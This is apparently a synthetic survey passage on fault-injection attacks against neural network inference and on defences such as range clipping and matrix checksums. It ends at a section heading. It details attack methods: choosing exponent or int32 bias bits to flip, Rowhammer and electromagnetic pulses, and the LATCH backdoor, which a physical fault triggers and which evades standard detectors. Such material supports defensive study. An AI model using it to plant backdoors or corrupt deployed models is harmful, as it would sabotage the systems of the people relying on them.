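# Hardening neural network computation against injected faults in the model and the inference code

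## Faults in neural network inference, random and deliberate

Fault injection is the deliberate disturbance of a computer's hardware so that it stores a wrong bit, computes a wrong value or executes a wrong instruction. The same faults also occur by accident. Research on such accidents began in 1975 with a handful of upsets in satellites, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues in *SoK* (2025), an introduction to the field. In 1997, researchers showed theoretically that an attacker could break encryption by deliberately causing hardware faults. Neural networks became a target about twenty years later.

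Inference, the running of a trained neural network, consists of arithmetic on a large store of numbers. A fault in that arithmetic may change nothing, crash the device, or produce a wrong answer that looks like any other answer. Operators who cannot change the chip can still use software to force values back into their normal range, check sums, run the computation again, or train the network to tolerate errors. Engineers designed most of these defences against faults caused by cosmic rays and failing circuits. Whether they also work against an attacker who chooses the fault depends on what a layer computes, how the hardware represents its numbers, and how much control the attacker has.

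### What one layer computes

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons. One neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced (the inputs x), multiplies each by a stored number (the weights w), adds up the products, adds one more stored number (the bias b) and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result y is the neuron's activation, and the next layer takes it as an input. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The processor keeps the running total of the sum in a register called the accumulator. The sums for a whole layer form a product of two matrices. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers, does the same arithmetic with a small set of weights that it reuses at every position in the image.

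*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) examines the points in this computation where a fault can occur, and how far the error spreads depends heavily on the point. An activation corrupted as it leaves its neuron affects every neuron in the next layer. If it is corrupted only as it enters a single multiplication, it affects just one neuron, as does a wrong weight or product. Corrupting the bias usually shifts the total a little, while corrupting the total directly can shift it a lot. A wrong weight does more damage in a convolutional layer, where weights are reused, because it corrupts its output channel at every position.

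A fault can affect instructions as well as stored parameters and intermediate values. The processor may skip an instruction or execute a different one from what the programmer wrote. A skipped branch can end a convolution loop early or remove a defence's own check. For data, Breier and colleagues distinguish an exact bit flip, which requires the most control, from a random change to a byte or word, which they consider the most practical data fault.

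### Why the position of the bit matters

Most networks learn their weights in float32, a format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a number e, and 23 fraction bits m. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

The exponent field of 0.5 holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the field's top bit changes it to 254 and the value to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38, whereas flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006. The same exponent flip does more damage to a weight of 1.5. Its exponent field becomes all ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN). The weight becomes NaN, and so does any sum that includes it.

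In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how single bit flips in the parameters affect whole networks. They flipped every bit of every parameter in eight small digit classifiers and tested a sample in 11 larger image classifiers. In most of the 19 networks, between 40 and 51% of parameters contained at least one bit whose flip alone reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. Almost all the harm came from flips in the exponent, especially in its top bit. In the models where they compared directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did harm. This is expected from the floating-point format, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is 0 and the next few bits are already 1. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can therefore only shrink a number that was already small.

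Small devices rarely run float32. They use quantization, which replaces each real number r by a small integer q:

q = round(r / S) + Z

S is a scale factor and Z is the integer that represents zero. The integers are usually int8, which covers −128 to 127. Flipping the top bit of an int8 weight changes it by 128 steps. With S = 1/128 and Z = 0, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64, and the flip turns it into −64, or −0.5. The corrupted weight is wrong but still within the range of ordinary weights.

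Quantized networks normally use 32 bits rather than 8 for the accumulator and the bias, because the product of two int8 numbers can reach 16,384 and a neuron may add up thousands of these products. Flipping bit k of an int32 bias changes it by 2^k steps, which is 8 steps for bit 3 and more than a billion for bit 30. A bit-flip attack called CoarseHammer targets such high-precision tensors. After the sum, the code rescales the total and clamps it to the int8 range, so a fault can push each output no further than 127 or −128. A corrupted accumulator therefore produces one wrong activation in one run, while a corrupted bias can hold an entire channel at the extreme value on every input until someone reloads the model.

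### How faults get in, and what one pulse does to each number format

Attackers can use a voltage or clock glitch to disturb the power supply or timing signal of the whole chip, or an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil to act on one region through the package. A laser can hit a single bit but requires opening the package. Rowhammer needs no equipment, only software that reads memory rows so often that neighbouring cells lose their charge. Liu and colleagues put typical success rates at 1.4% for glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and near 100% for lasers, but these figures are rough because each rests on one cited experiment. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for glitching and electromagnetic pulses on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, running 8-bit image classifiers.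 Electromagnetic pulses produced one particular change to one particular byte in 5.8 to 34.3% of attempts, and voltage glitches did so in 32.2 to 100%. These experiments used laboratory boards that signalled when the targeted operation began, which a deployed product would not do.

*The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of number formats. The researchers loaded the weights of four image classifiers into a memory chip, 4 megabytes at a time, fired one electromagnetic pulse at it, read the bytes back and ran the damaged network on an ordinary graphics card. They tested 352 damaged networks, with weights in float32, float16, int8 or int4. The pulse corrupted about the same share of bits in every format, from 6.0% in float32 to 7.5% in int8, so differences in accuracy reflect the format rather than the amount of corruption.

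| Network and format | No fault | Pulse on first part | Pulse on middle part | Pulse on last part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, int8 | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-50, int8 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, int4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, float32 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, float16 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, int8 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
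| VGG-11, int4 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The share of ImageNet pictures that the floating-point networks labeled correctly almost always fell to the chance level of 0.1%. On average, 1.27% of the float32 weights in a damaged block had become NaN, and others had grown to around 10^38. Integer weights cannot become NaN or grow that large. If anything, the comparison puts the integer networks at a disadvantage, because 4 megabytes hold four times as many int8 weights as float32 weights, so the pulse covers more of the network.

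Breier and colleagues conclude that int8 offers the best balance of accuracy and resilience, which seems right when the fault's location is unknown. But every format collapses when the fault hits the first part of the network. The early layers are small, and all later layers depend on them. VGG-11 survives a fault in the middle because it has a very large layer there, about 98 megabytes in int8, and a single pulse alters only about 0.6% of that layer's weights. The pulse also damaged the same addresses each time, across power cycles and over several days, so an attacker who knows the memory layout does not have to leave the fault's location to chance.

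### Transient and persistent faults

A transient fault affects one computation and is gone on the next run, while a persistent fault stays until someone reloads the data. Some defences work against only one kind. For example, running an inference twice and comparing the outputs exposes a transient fault that struck one of the runs, but it misses a weight with a flipped bit, because both runs read the same wrong weight and produce the same output.

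Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired single electromagnetic pulses at a commercial USB accelerator and judged each pulse's effect by the network's accuracy on 512 pictures. They fired 256 pulses at a sensitive spot while the device ran ResNet-50. Of these, 122 had no measurable effect, 7 changed accuracy slightly, 48 hung the device, and 79 drove accuracy below 5%, where it stayed until the experimenters reloaded the model. Across three networks and two timings, 18 to 31% of pulses caused this lasting collapse. The accelerator reported no error when it happened.

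In one of the two timings, the pulse fired a second before inference began, while the stick sat idle with a model loaded. Accuracy collapsed about as often as with the other timing. A defence that verifies the weights only at loading therefore leaves them exposed for as long as the model stays in memory. Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulse had hit the weights, the compiled instructions or some configuration value. All their figures come from one stick, without matching runs in which no pulse fired. The persistence of the faults is hard to dispute, because reloading restored normal accuracy every time.

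### Detecting, correcting, masking

A defence that detects a fault raises an alarm and leaves the response to the rest of the system, which may repeat the inference, reload the model or shut down. A defence that corrects a fault restores the right value. A fault is masked when it produces a wrong value that goes undetected but has no effect on the answer.

Neural networks mask many faults without added protection. One reason is ReLU, which zeroes the large negative sums that corrupted negative weights tend to cause. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in a small digit classifier with a variant that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. Quantization also helps. Hommes and colleagues found that single-byte faults did not change the accuracy of ordinary 8-bit networks. The faults did harm only in networks that the experimenters had tampered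 with beforehand so that changing that one byte would switch the output to a chosen class.

Masking a fault is as good as correcting it when the fault is accidental, but a masked fault raises no alarm, so an attacker can try again. Detection can miss serious damage because the outputs may look normal. Of 22 collapses that Kučerák and colleagues recorded in full, 12 pushed the network's outputs to the largest values the device can represent. In the other 10, the outputs were wrong but stayed within their usual range.

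### A ladder of adversaries

How much a defence is worth depends on whom it faces. Five cases, in rising order of control, cover most of the literature:

1. **Random error.** Nobody chooses anything. Studies usually model it as a flip of one bit, drawn uniformly from all bits.
2. **Blind attacker.** This attacker can cause faults at will but cannot direct them. For VGG16, a large classifier in float32, Hong and colleagues put the chance that one blind flip does serious damage at no less than 1.32%. Knowing the model does not raise that figure, because the attacker has no means of acting on the knowledge.
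3. **Attacker who controls place or time, but not value.** An electromagnetic probe over a known spot is the typical case. When Kučerák and colleagues pulsed the idle stick at 2,750 random probe positions, they saw three clear collapses, about 0.1%. At the spot they had found by searching, the rate was 18 to 29%, depending on the network.
4. **Attacker who picks exact bits and repeats.** On the same VGG16, always striking the top exponent bit of some unknown weight succeeds 42.1% of the time by the estimate of Hong and colleagues, and choosing the weight as well brings that to 100%. Integer weights raise the price without removing the problem: the earlier work that Breier and colleagues review includes a search that brought quantized classifiers to nearly 0% accuracy with about 13 flips.
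5. **Adaptive attacker.** This attacker also knows the defence, and plans the faults so that it does not react.

Most published hardware attacks have given the attacker only limited control. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier studies on physical devices and rate the precision of 12 as low, meaning that the fault served its purpose but the change to the data was not exact. None of the 17 made a network assign a chosen input to a class the attacker had picked. Their own result is evidence that attackers are beginning to overcome this limit, at least on microcontrollers.

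### What the usual measures leave out

Evaluations of defences often use four measures. The silent data corruption (SDC) rate is the share of injected faults after which the computation finishes without an alarm and gives a wrong result. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended effect. Overhead is the extra time, memory or energy that a defence uses, relative to the unprotected network. Coverage is the share of harmful faults that the defence detects or corrects.

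Fault and attack success rates depend on which attempts are counted. When the USB accelerator was pulsed during inference, 58% of the VGG-11 runs that finished gave degraded results, compared with 41% for ResNet-50. Over all pulses, the rates are 35% and 34%. The gap nearly disappears because VGG-11 hung the device more than twice as often, and the first calculation leaves out hung runs. Similarly, Hommes and colleagues report 100% success for an attack on one multiply-and-add instruction, but they count only the 13% of attempts in which the intended fault landed, so the success rate over all attempts is 13%.

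Coverage hides a larger assumption. Let P(f) be the probability of drawing fault f in the test, and d(f) the probability that the defence catches it. Then

coverage = Σ P(f)·d(f) / Σ P(f)

with both sums over the harmful faults. For random errors, nature supplies P, and the average is the right thing to measure. Suppose a defence misses one harmful fault in a thousand and a device suffers one harmful fault a year. It will then go wrong unnoticed about once in a thousand years. An attacker who can choose the fault also chooses P, and puts all the weight on the fault that the defence misses. Coverage against that attacker is the smallest d(f), and for a fixed check with a single blind spot that is zero.

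An attacker who often misses can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If the right fault lands with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.13 and ten tries, this gives 75%; Hommes and colleagues observed 76%. Locking the system after repeated alarms can help. Against 99.9% coverage, an attacker injecting faults at random would set off about a thousand alarms for every harmful fault that went undetected, so a lock after the third alarm would stop nearly all such attempts. But an attacker who knows which faults go undetected, and whose near misses do no visible harm, may set off no alarms.

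Random testing also cannot show that a defence has no blind spots. If a defence catches all of 1,000 random harmful faults, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of such faults. About 42% of VGG16's 138 million weights are vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit, which makes about 58 million harmful flips. A defence with a 0.3% miss rate would miss roughly 175,000 of them.

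Experiments show that deliberately chosen faults can do far more damage than random ones. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters, and then show that a single bit flip can cause a loss of over 90%. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report a similar contrast in language models, with a mean accuracy of 0.573 after random flips and 0.052 after flips of bits found by searching. Their comparison used 15 random bits, and the preprint's dramatic claims need replication, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

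Even in the worst case, an attacker can cause only the faults that the hardware allows, so a defence does no harm by missing the others. But the possible faults vary from chip to chip, and developers of software defences seldom know which chip their code will run on. In a database of 12 memory configurations that Hong and colleagues used, the number of cells that Rowhammer could flip from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538.

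## Clipping and range restriction of activations

Range restriction, or clipping, limits the damage from faults by replacing activations outside the interval profiled in normal operation. It either forces such a value back into the interval or sets it to zero. This takes little computation and needs no retraining or second run of the network. It removes the largest errors, such as the jump from 0.5 to about 10^38 that one flipped exponent bit causes in float32. It doesn't correct faulty values that stay inside the interval, so its effectiveness depends on how much harm those values can do.

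### Finding the bounds and placing them

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a version of range restriction that an engineer adds to a finished network in three steps.

The engineer first runs the network on clean training data and records the smallest and largest values at every activation layer. ReLU outputs never fall below zero, so only their maximum needs measuring. Functions with fixed bounds, such as tanh (−1 to 1), need no measuring. Chen and colleagues sampled about a fifth of each training set. For VGG16 this took around an hour, and the recorded maxima settled quickly as they added images.

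By default, Ranger sets the upper bound on activations to the largest value seen during profiling. Lowering this bound would neutralize more faults but also truncate more normal values. With the default, VGG16 activations exceeded their bounds in only 5 of 50,000 unseen cases, and truncating them did no measurable harm. Chen and colleagues tested eight networks and found that accuracy was unchanged in seven and rose by 0.004 percentage points in the eighth.

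The last step inserts the restriction into the network, as a minimum and a maximum operation after each activation layer. Faults can also occur in the operations between activation layers, so some of those operations need restriction too. Suppose that one activation layer has an upper bound of 10 and the next has a bound of 1,000. Between them, a pooling operation, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, should output 2, but a fault turns the 2 into 1,026. The following convolution spreads that value to all its outputs, and the second activation layer can only cut it to 1,000. Without a fault, pooling cannot produce a number larger than its inputs, so the bound of 10 also applies to its output. Clipping the output there reduces the faulty value to 10, much closer to the correct 2. Ranger therefore copies each activation layer's bounds to any pooling or reshaping operation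 that directly follows it. Where the network joins the outputs of two layers, Ranger uses the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds.

This placement explains why Ranger did better than the older method of replacing ReLU with tanh throughout the network. In two networks that steer cars, 4.76 to 9.48% of random faults still changed the predicted steering angle by more than 120 degrees after the switch to tanh, compared with 0 to 0.27% with Ranger.

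Ranger increases the number of arithmetic operations by only 0.53% on average. Measured running time on graphics cards rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds per inference.

### Truncating, zeroing and rescaling

Designers disagree about what to do with a value once it has crossed the bound. Ranger truncates, which means that it moves the value to the nearest end of the interval:

r(x) = T_up if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; x otherwise

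Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, treat such a value as the product of a fault and discard it:

r(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T; 0 otherwise

The idea came from pruning and dropout, which remove neurons from a network permanently or during training and show how well networks tolerate missing values.

A third rule comes from Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They work with feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter of a convolutional layer produces from an image. One corrupted weight can push a large part of such a grid out of range. Truncation and zeroing then flatten all of those activations to a single number and erase the pattern among them. Rescaling tries to preserve the pattern by squeezing the out-of-range values of a feature map f back into the interval:

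r(x) = (x − min f) × (T_up − T_low) / (max f − min f) + T_low if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; x otherwise

With an interval from 0 to 10 and a feature map that contains just four values, the rules give these results:

| Value before restriction | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Rescaling keeps 20 below 100, but it also puts the former 20 below the untouched 5, so it restores the pattern only in part.

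Zeroing makes the choice of threshold more important, because a legitimate value just above the threshold becomes zero. Hoang and colleagues therefore tune each layer's threshold under simulated faults. They start with the interval from zero to the largest value seen in profiling and test four evenly spaced thresholds, scoring each by the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. They then repeat the search in a smaller interval around the best threshold. The best threshold was always below the profiled maximum. In the layer whose curve they show, even thresholds above that maximum did far better than no threshold. This would make sense if the harmful values are far above the normal range, because almost any threshold would then catch them.

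The formulas also differ in how they treat NaN. Under the usual floating-point rules, every comparison with NaN is false, so NaN falls under "otherwise" in all three formulas. The truncating and rescaling rules return it unchanged, while the zeroing rule of Hoang and colleagues replaces it with zero. Geissler and colleagues write the zeroing rule as zero for values above or below the bounds and x otherwise, which gives the same results for ordinary numbers but returns NaN unchanged.

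This detail matters in practice, since Breier and colleagues' electromagnetic pulses turned more than 1% of the float32 weights in a damaged block into NaN. Geissler and colleagues handle such cases separately by monitoring every layer for NaN and infinity. They count any run that produces either as a detected failure and assume that a fallback system or a repeated run takes over.

### Why harmful random faults are usually large

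The case for clipping relies on monotonic functions, in which a larger input never gives a smaller output, or never gives a larger one. ReLU is monotonic, and so is multiplication by a fixed weight. If a fault adds an error δ to a value that is then multiplied by w, the error becomes δw, which grows with δ. Chen and colleagues argue that most steps in a network are monotonic and that the whole network is therefore approximately monotonic. It follows that a fault that causes a large error at the output must usually have caused a large error where it occurred. Clipping makes that error small, much as if the fault had hit a low-order bit instead of a high-order one, and networks tolerate small errors well.

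This is only approximately true because weights can be positive or negative, so errors can cancel or reinforce one another on the way to the output. The argument also covers only a single error, so it may not hold when a fault produces thousands of moderate errors at once.

Geissler and colleagues checked the premise on three float32 classifiers by flipping randomly chosen sign and exponent bits in either the weights or the layer outputs. For each run, they recorded whether any activation left its profiled range and whether the label changed from right to wrong. With weight faults in ResNet-50, the label became wrong in 98.1% of the runs with an out-of-range activation and 0.005% of the runs without one. Flips of the top exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of the wrong labels.

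An out-of-range activation is therefore a good indicator of random weight faults in float32. Clipping alone masks a fault silently, but a program that also counts how often it clips a value can detect the fault and reload the weights. False alarms were more common when the bit flips hit layer outputs, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, because many of the out-of-range values there were harmless.

### Results on random faults

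Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six classifiers and the two steering networks. In each run they flipped one random bit in the output of one operation. Most tests used 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a binary point at a fixed position. They counted a result as silent data corruption if a classifier gave the wrong label or a steering network's angle was off by more than a set limit. They used four limits, from 15 to 120 degrees.

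| Networks | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| All eight networks, 16-bit numbers | 15.11% | 0.93% |

For the two steering networks together, Chen and colleagues report a fall from 23.76 to 2.49%. The simple averages of the two rows would be 22.7 and 3.9%, so the combined figure presumably uses a different weighting. Neither average shows the large difference between the networks. Dave computes its angle with an arctangent, which compresses all inputs into a narrow band of outputs. A small error before that step can therefore change the angle greatly, even after clipping. A retrained version that outputs degrees directly was more accurate and more resilient with Ranger.

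These rates depend on a mild fault model. Chen and colleagues assume at most one fault per run and none in the processor's control logic. They also assume that error-correcting codes or parity checks protect the main memory, caches and registers, so they did not test flipped weights. They used ten inputs per network, all of which the network handled correctly without faults.

The tests also exclude the last layer, where each value is the score of one class. Chen and colleagues tried restricting these scores and found that it did not help, probably because a fault can still raise a wrong class's score to its normal maximum, which can be enough to beat the right class. The last layer produces only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16, so random faults rarely hit it, and computing it twice would add little computation. However, an attacker who can choose where a fault occurs has a strong reason to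 target this layer.

Hoang and colleagues used a harsher fault model, in which random bit flips persist and accumulate in the memory that holds the weights. At a rate of one flipped bit in 100,000, their tuned thresholds improved the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by 68.92%. They appear to mean percentage points, because they call a rise from 51.16 to 69.36% in AlexNet an improvement of 18.19%. VGG-16 scores 82.8% without faults, so the damaged network without clipping must have scored close to the 10% that guessing achieves. In a network with about 15 million float32 weights, a common size for this version of VGG-16, this fault rate means about 4,700 flipped bits.

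Clipping also improved the worst cases. At a rate of 5 flips per 100 million bits, accuracy fell to 13.66% in the worst unprotected AlexNet run but stayed close to the normal 72.8% in the worst run with clipping.

For accidental errors in float32 or wide fixed-point networks, then, clipping is a good bargain.

### One chosen flip in a floating-point network

Hong and colleagues tested clipping from an attacker's perspective in 2019. They counted the weights vulnerable to a single bit flip with ordinary ReLU and with two capped versions. ReLU6 caps every activation at 6, and the other version caps each layer's activations at the largest value observed in that layer, which is almost the same as Ranger's default bound.

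| Network and activation function | Accuracy without faults | Share of vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ReLU | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet, cap at observed maximum | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| AlexNet, ReLU6 | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| VGG16, ReLU | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG16, cap at observed maximum | 64.28% | 12.14% |
| VGG16, ReLU6 | 38.58% | 11.67% |

Capping activations at the observed maximum protects most of the vulnerable weights without reducing accuracy. Switching a trained network to ReLU6 is a poor choice. In VGG16, it lowers accuracy by more than 25 percentage points and reduces the share of vulnerable weights by less than half a point more than the looser cap does. Accuracy drops because the function is changed after training. A small digit classifier trained with ReLU6 from the start lost almost no accuracy, and its share of vulnerable weights fell from 50.2% to 1.4%.

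How much the cap helps depends on the attacker. If only the top exponent bits matter, an attacker who flips one random bit in VGG16's weights does serious damage about 1.3% of the time without the cap and 0.4% with it. The cap reduces the success rate by the same proportion for an attacker who can hit the top exponent bit of a weight without knowing which weight it is. It doesn't hinder an attacker who knows the model and can choose the exact bit, because 12.14% of VGG16's weights, almost 17 million, are still vulnerable, and the attacker needs only one.

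Some of the weights that remain vulnerable belong to the last layer, whose outputs go to the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, without passing through a capped ReLU. Hong and colleagues point out this gap when they discuss the digit classifier, but it cannot fully explain the vulnerability that remains in the larger networks. The last layer holds about 4.1 million weights in both AlexNet and VGG16, which is 6.7% of AlexNet's weights but only 3% of VGG16's. It could account for most of the vulnerable weights that remain in AlexNet, but roughly three quarters of those in VGG16 must lie in earlier layers, where the network fails even though the cap acts on the corrupted outputs.

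Less often, a flip changes the label without triggering a bound. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, each with nine sign and exponent bits. If the 0.005% rate that Geissler and colleagues measured for in-range faults applied to all of these bits, about 11,500 single flips would change the label of any given image while every activation stayed within its profiled range. An adaptive attacker would need to find only one of them. The estimate is rough because the rate's margin of error is almost as large as the rate itself.

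### What a bound guarantees

Suppose that the clip executes correctly, that its stored bounds are intact, and that the lower bound is zero. No activation leaving the clip can then be wrong by more than T, the upper bound. If a fault has corrupted a set F of the inputs to a neuron in the next layer, that neuron's total can move by at most

T × Σ|wᵢ|, summed over the inputs i in F

With T = 10 and weights of 0.05, one wrong activation moves the total by at most 0.5. If a fault corrupts a whole channel, a 3×3 filter reads nine wrong values from that channel, so its total can move by 4.5 at every position in the image. The bound limits the size of each error but not the number of errors. Ranger's best results come from flips of single values, whereas a corrupted weight in a convolutional layer affects a channel at every position.

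Range restriction does not guarantee that the final answer is correct. The bounds come from clean images of every class, and nearly all the images in each class that the network recognizes correctly produce activations entirely within those bounds. An attacker who could set every activation in one layer to any value within the bounds could therefore get any label they wanted by copying the activations of one of these images. Better profiling would not prevent this, because any bounds loose enough to preserve normal accuracy allow it.

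Real attackers can corrupt far fewer values than that. The minimum number they need has to be measured experimentally, and integer networks have been the most instructive case.

### Biases in integer networks

Chen and colleagues did not test Ranger on 8-bit networks, but they expected it to work there because they thought a harmful fault has to be large in any number format. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called CoarseHammer that is a hard test of that expectation.

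The attack targets the few small tensors that quantized networks keep at high precision, mainly the int32 biases in convolutional networks. The effect of a flip depends on the factor by which the code rescales the total before clamping it. If the factor is 1/256, flipping bit k of a bias shifts every output of its channel by 2^k/256 steps. Because int8 has only 256 values, flipping any bit from 16 to 31 shifts the outputs by at least the whole range and pins the channel to one end of it. Half of the 32 bits have this effect in this example, so an attacker who can flip a bit in the bias has little need to choose which one.

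The direction of the shift depends on the sign of the stored bias. The high bits of a small positive bias are 0, and flipping any of them except the sign bit drives the channel to its maximum. The high bits of a small negative bias are 1, and the same flip drives the channel to its minimum, which is zero after a ReLU. Zero is a normal activation, so clipping at an upper bound cannot catch this fault, whatever the bound.

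Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in six convolutional networks and recorded the squared change in the output scores. This change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias tensor as for a flip in a typical int8 weight tensor. In ResNet18, the median accuracy loss from a single flip was 75 percentage points in the high-precision numbers and zero in the int8 weights.

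Random testing hardly ever reveals this weakness. The int8 tensors hold between 90.3 and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks, so most random flips hit them and do little damage. The median accuracy of five of the six networks was almost unchanged after up to 64 random flips. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped bits only in the high-precision numbers, accuracy fell within 32 flips to the level of always guessing the most common class in at least 89.8% of runs. ResNet50 was the most resistant network, with a median of 14 flips in successful runs.

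An attacker using CoarseHammer needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights, and the attack can use any bit in the targeted tensors. The attacker has some control over where the fault occurs but little over its value. Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack on a desktop computer through Rowhammer. The median accuracy of an unclipped ResNet18 fell from 95.9% to 9.3%, and that of ResNet50 from 96.1% to 21.6%.

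To test range restriction, they added Ranger's clips to all six networks, profiled the bounds on separate data and repeated the runs with the same flips. The success rate did not change for any network. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's bounds were the two ends of the int8 range. This is because whoever quantizes a network runs it on sample data and sets the scale factor so that the int8 range covers the activations that occur. Ranger's profiling repeats nearly the same measurement and produces nearly the same limits, so its clip would cut off only values that the clamp has already removed. An alarm that counts out-of-range activations also fails in these layers, because no activation can be out of range.

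Abumandour and colleagues then tried stricter bounds, with a separate interval for each channel and a clip after every operation up to the final scores. CoarseHammer's success rate fell from 89.8 to 66.5% on ResNet50 but remained between 96.8 and 100% on the other five networks. A per-channel bound limits a corrupted channel to its normal maximum, but the channel still has that value at every position of every image, so it carries no information about the image. ResNet50 may have benefited more because it already needed the most flips, so even a small increase from tighter bounds would make more runs reach the limit of 32 flips before the network fails.

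These clipping tests assume that every bit the attacker selects flips. This favors the attacker but matters little for the comparison, because the protected and unprotected networks received the same flips. The result shows that Chen and colleagues' findings for Ranger do not carry over to 8-bit networks with unprotected memory. Chen and colleagues assumed that other mechanisms protect the memory, so this is not a failure of Ranger at its original task.

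CoarseHammer also reduced four language models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, by flipping bits in the numbers that rescale activations between layers and in some biases. Abumandour and colleagues did not try clipping on these models, so its effect on them is still unknown. Many language models store the rescaling numbers in floating point, where a flip can produce the enormous values that clipping handles best, so clipping could well work better on those models.

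### A trigger within the normal range

A single wrong activation within the normal range can also be enough to change a network's output, as Hommes and colleagues showed with tampered networks. Their attack, LATCH, relies on a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network choose a particular class when a certain signal appears. Most backdoors respond to a pattern in the input image, but this one responds to one activation inside the network, at a place where the attacker has found that a physical fault reliably produces a particular value.

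In the main experiments, that value was 127, the maximum for int8. A variant responded to a single input pixel whose value was well inside the normal pixel range.

Hommes and colleagues did not test LATCH against clipping, but the formulas suggest that a clip with an upper bound of 127 would not protect against it, because the clip returns 127 unchanged. A layer with a lower profiled maximum would offer some protection, because the clip would reduce the faulty value, perhaps to below the level that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows the bound could plant a backdoor that responds to a lower value, as long as normal images rarely produce that value at the same place.

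Standard tools for inspecting a network before deployment do poorly against this kind of planted backdoor, although inspection is the more natural defence. Hommes and colleagues tried four well-known detectors on networks with the trigger in the second convolutional layer. One flagged the digit classifier, and none flagged the CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of these detectors look for a suspicious pattern in the input, but the input image in this attack is clean.

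## Checksums on matrix products: the algebra and the cost

Clipping does nothing about a wrong value that stays within the normal range, but a checksum can expose it. Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of matrix products, and a program can predict the row and column sums of a product from the two matrices it multiplies. It then adds up the entries it actually computed and compares the totals with the predicted sums. Huang and Abraham introduced this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), in 1984 for grids of small processors that multiply matrices.

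### Predicting the sums

Let C = AB. Each entry of C is a sum of products:

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ

Adding up column j of C and changing the order of the two sums gives

Σᵢ cᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ aᵢₖ) bₖⱼ

The bracket is the sum of column k of A, so the column sums of C equal the column sums of A, written as a row, times B. Similarly, the row sums of C equal A times the row sums of B.

If A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72, which are the column sums of C. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93, which are the row sums of C.

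A program can get both predictions from a single multiplication. As Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs*, it appends the column sums to A as an extra row and the row sums to B as an extra column, and multiplies the enlarged matrices. The result contains C with its predicted sums along the edges:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Predicted row sum |
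|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Predicted column sum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The number in the corner, 4×11 + 6×15 = 134, predicts the sum of all four entries.

### Locating and correcting an error

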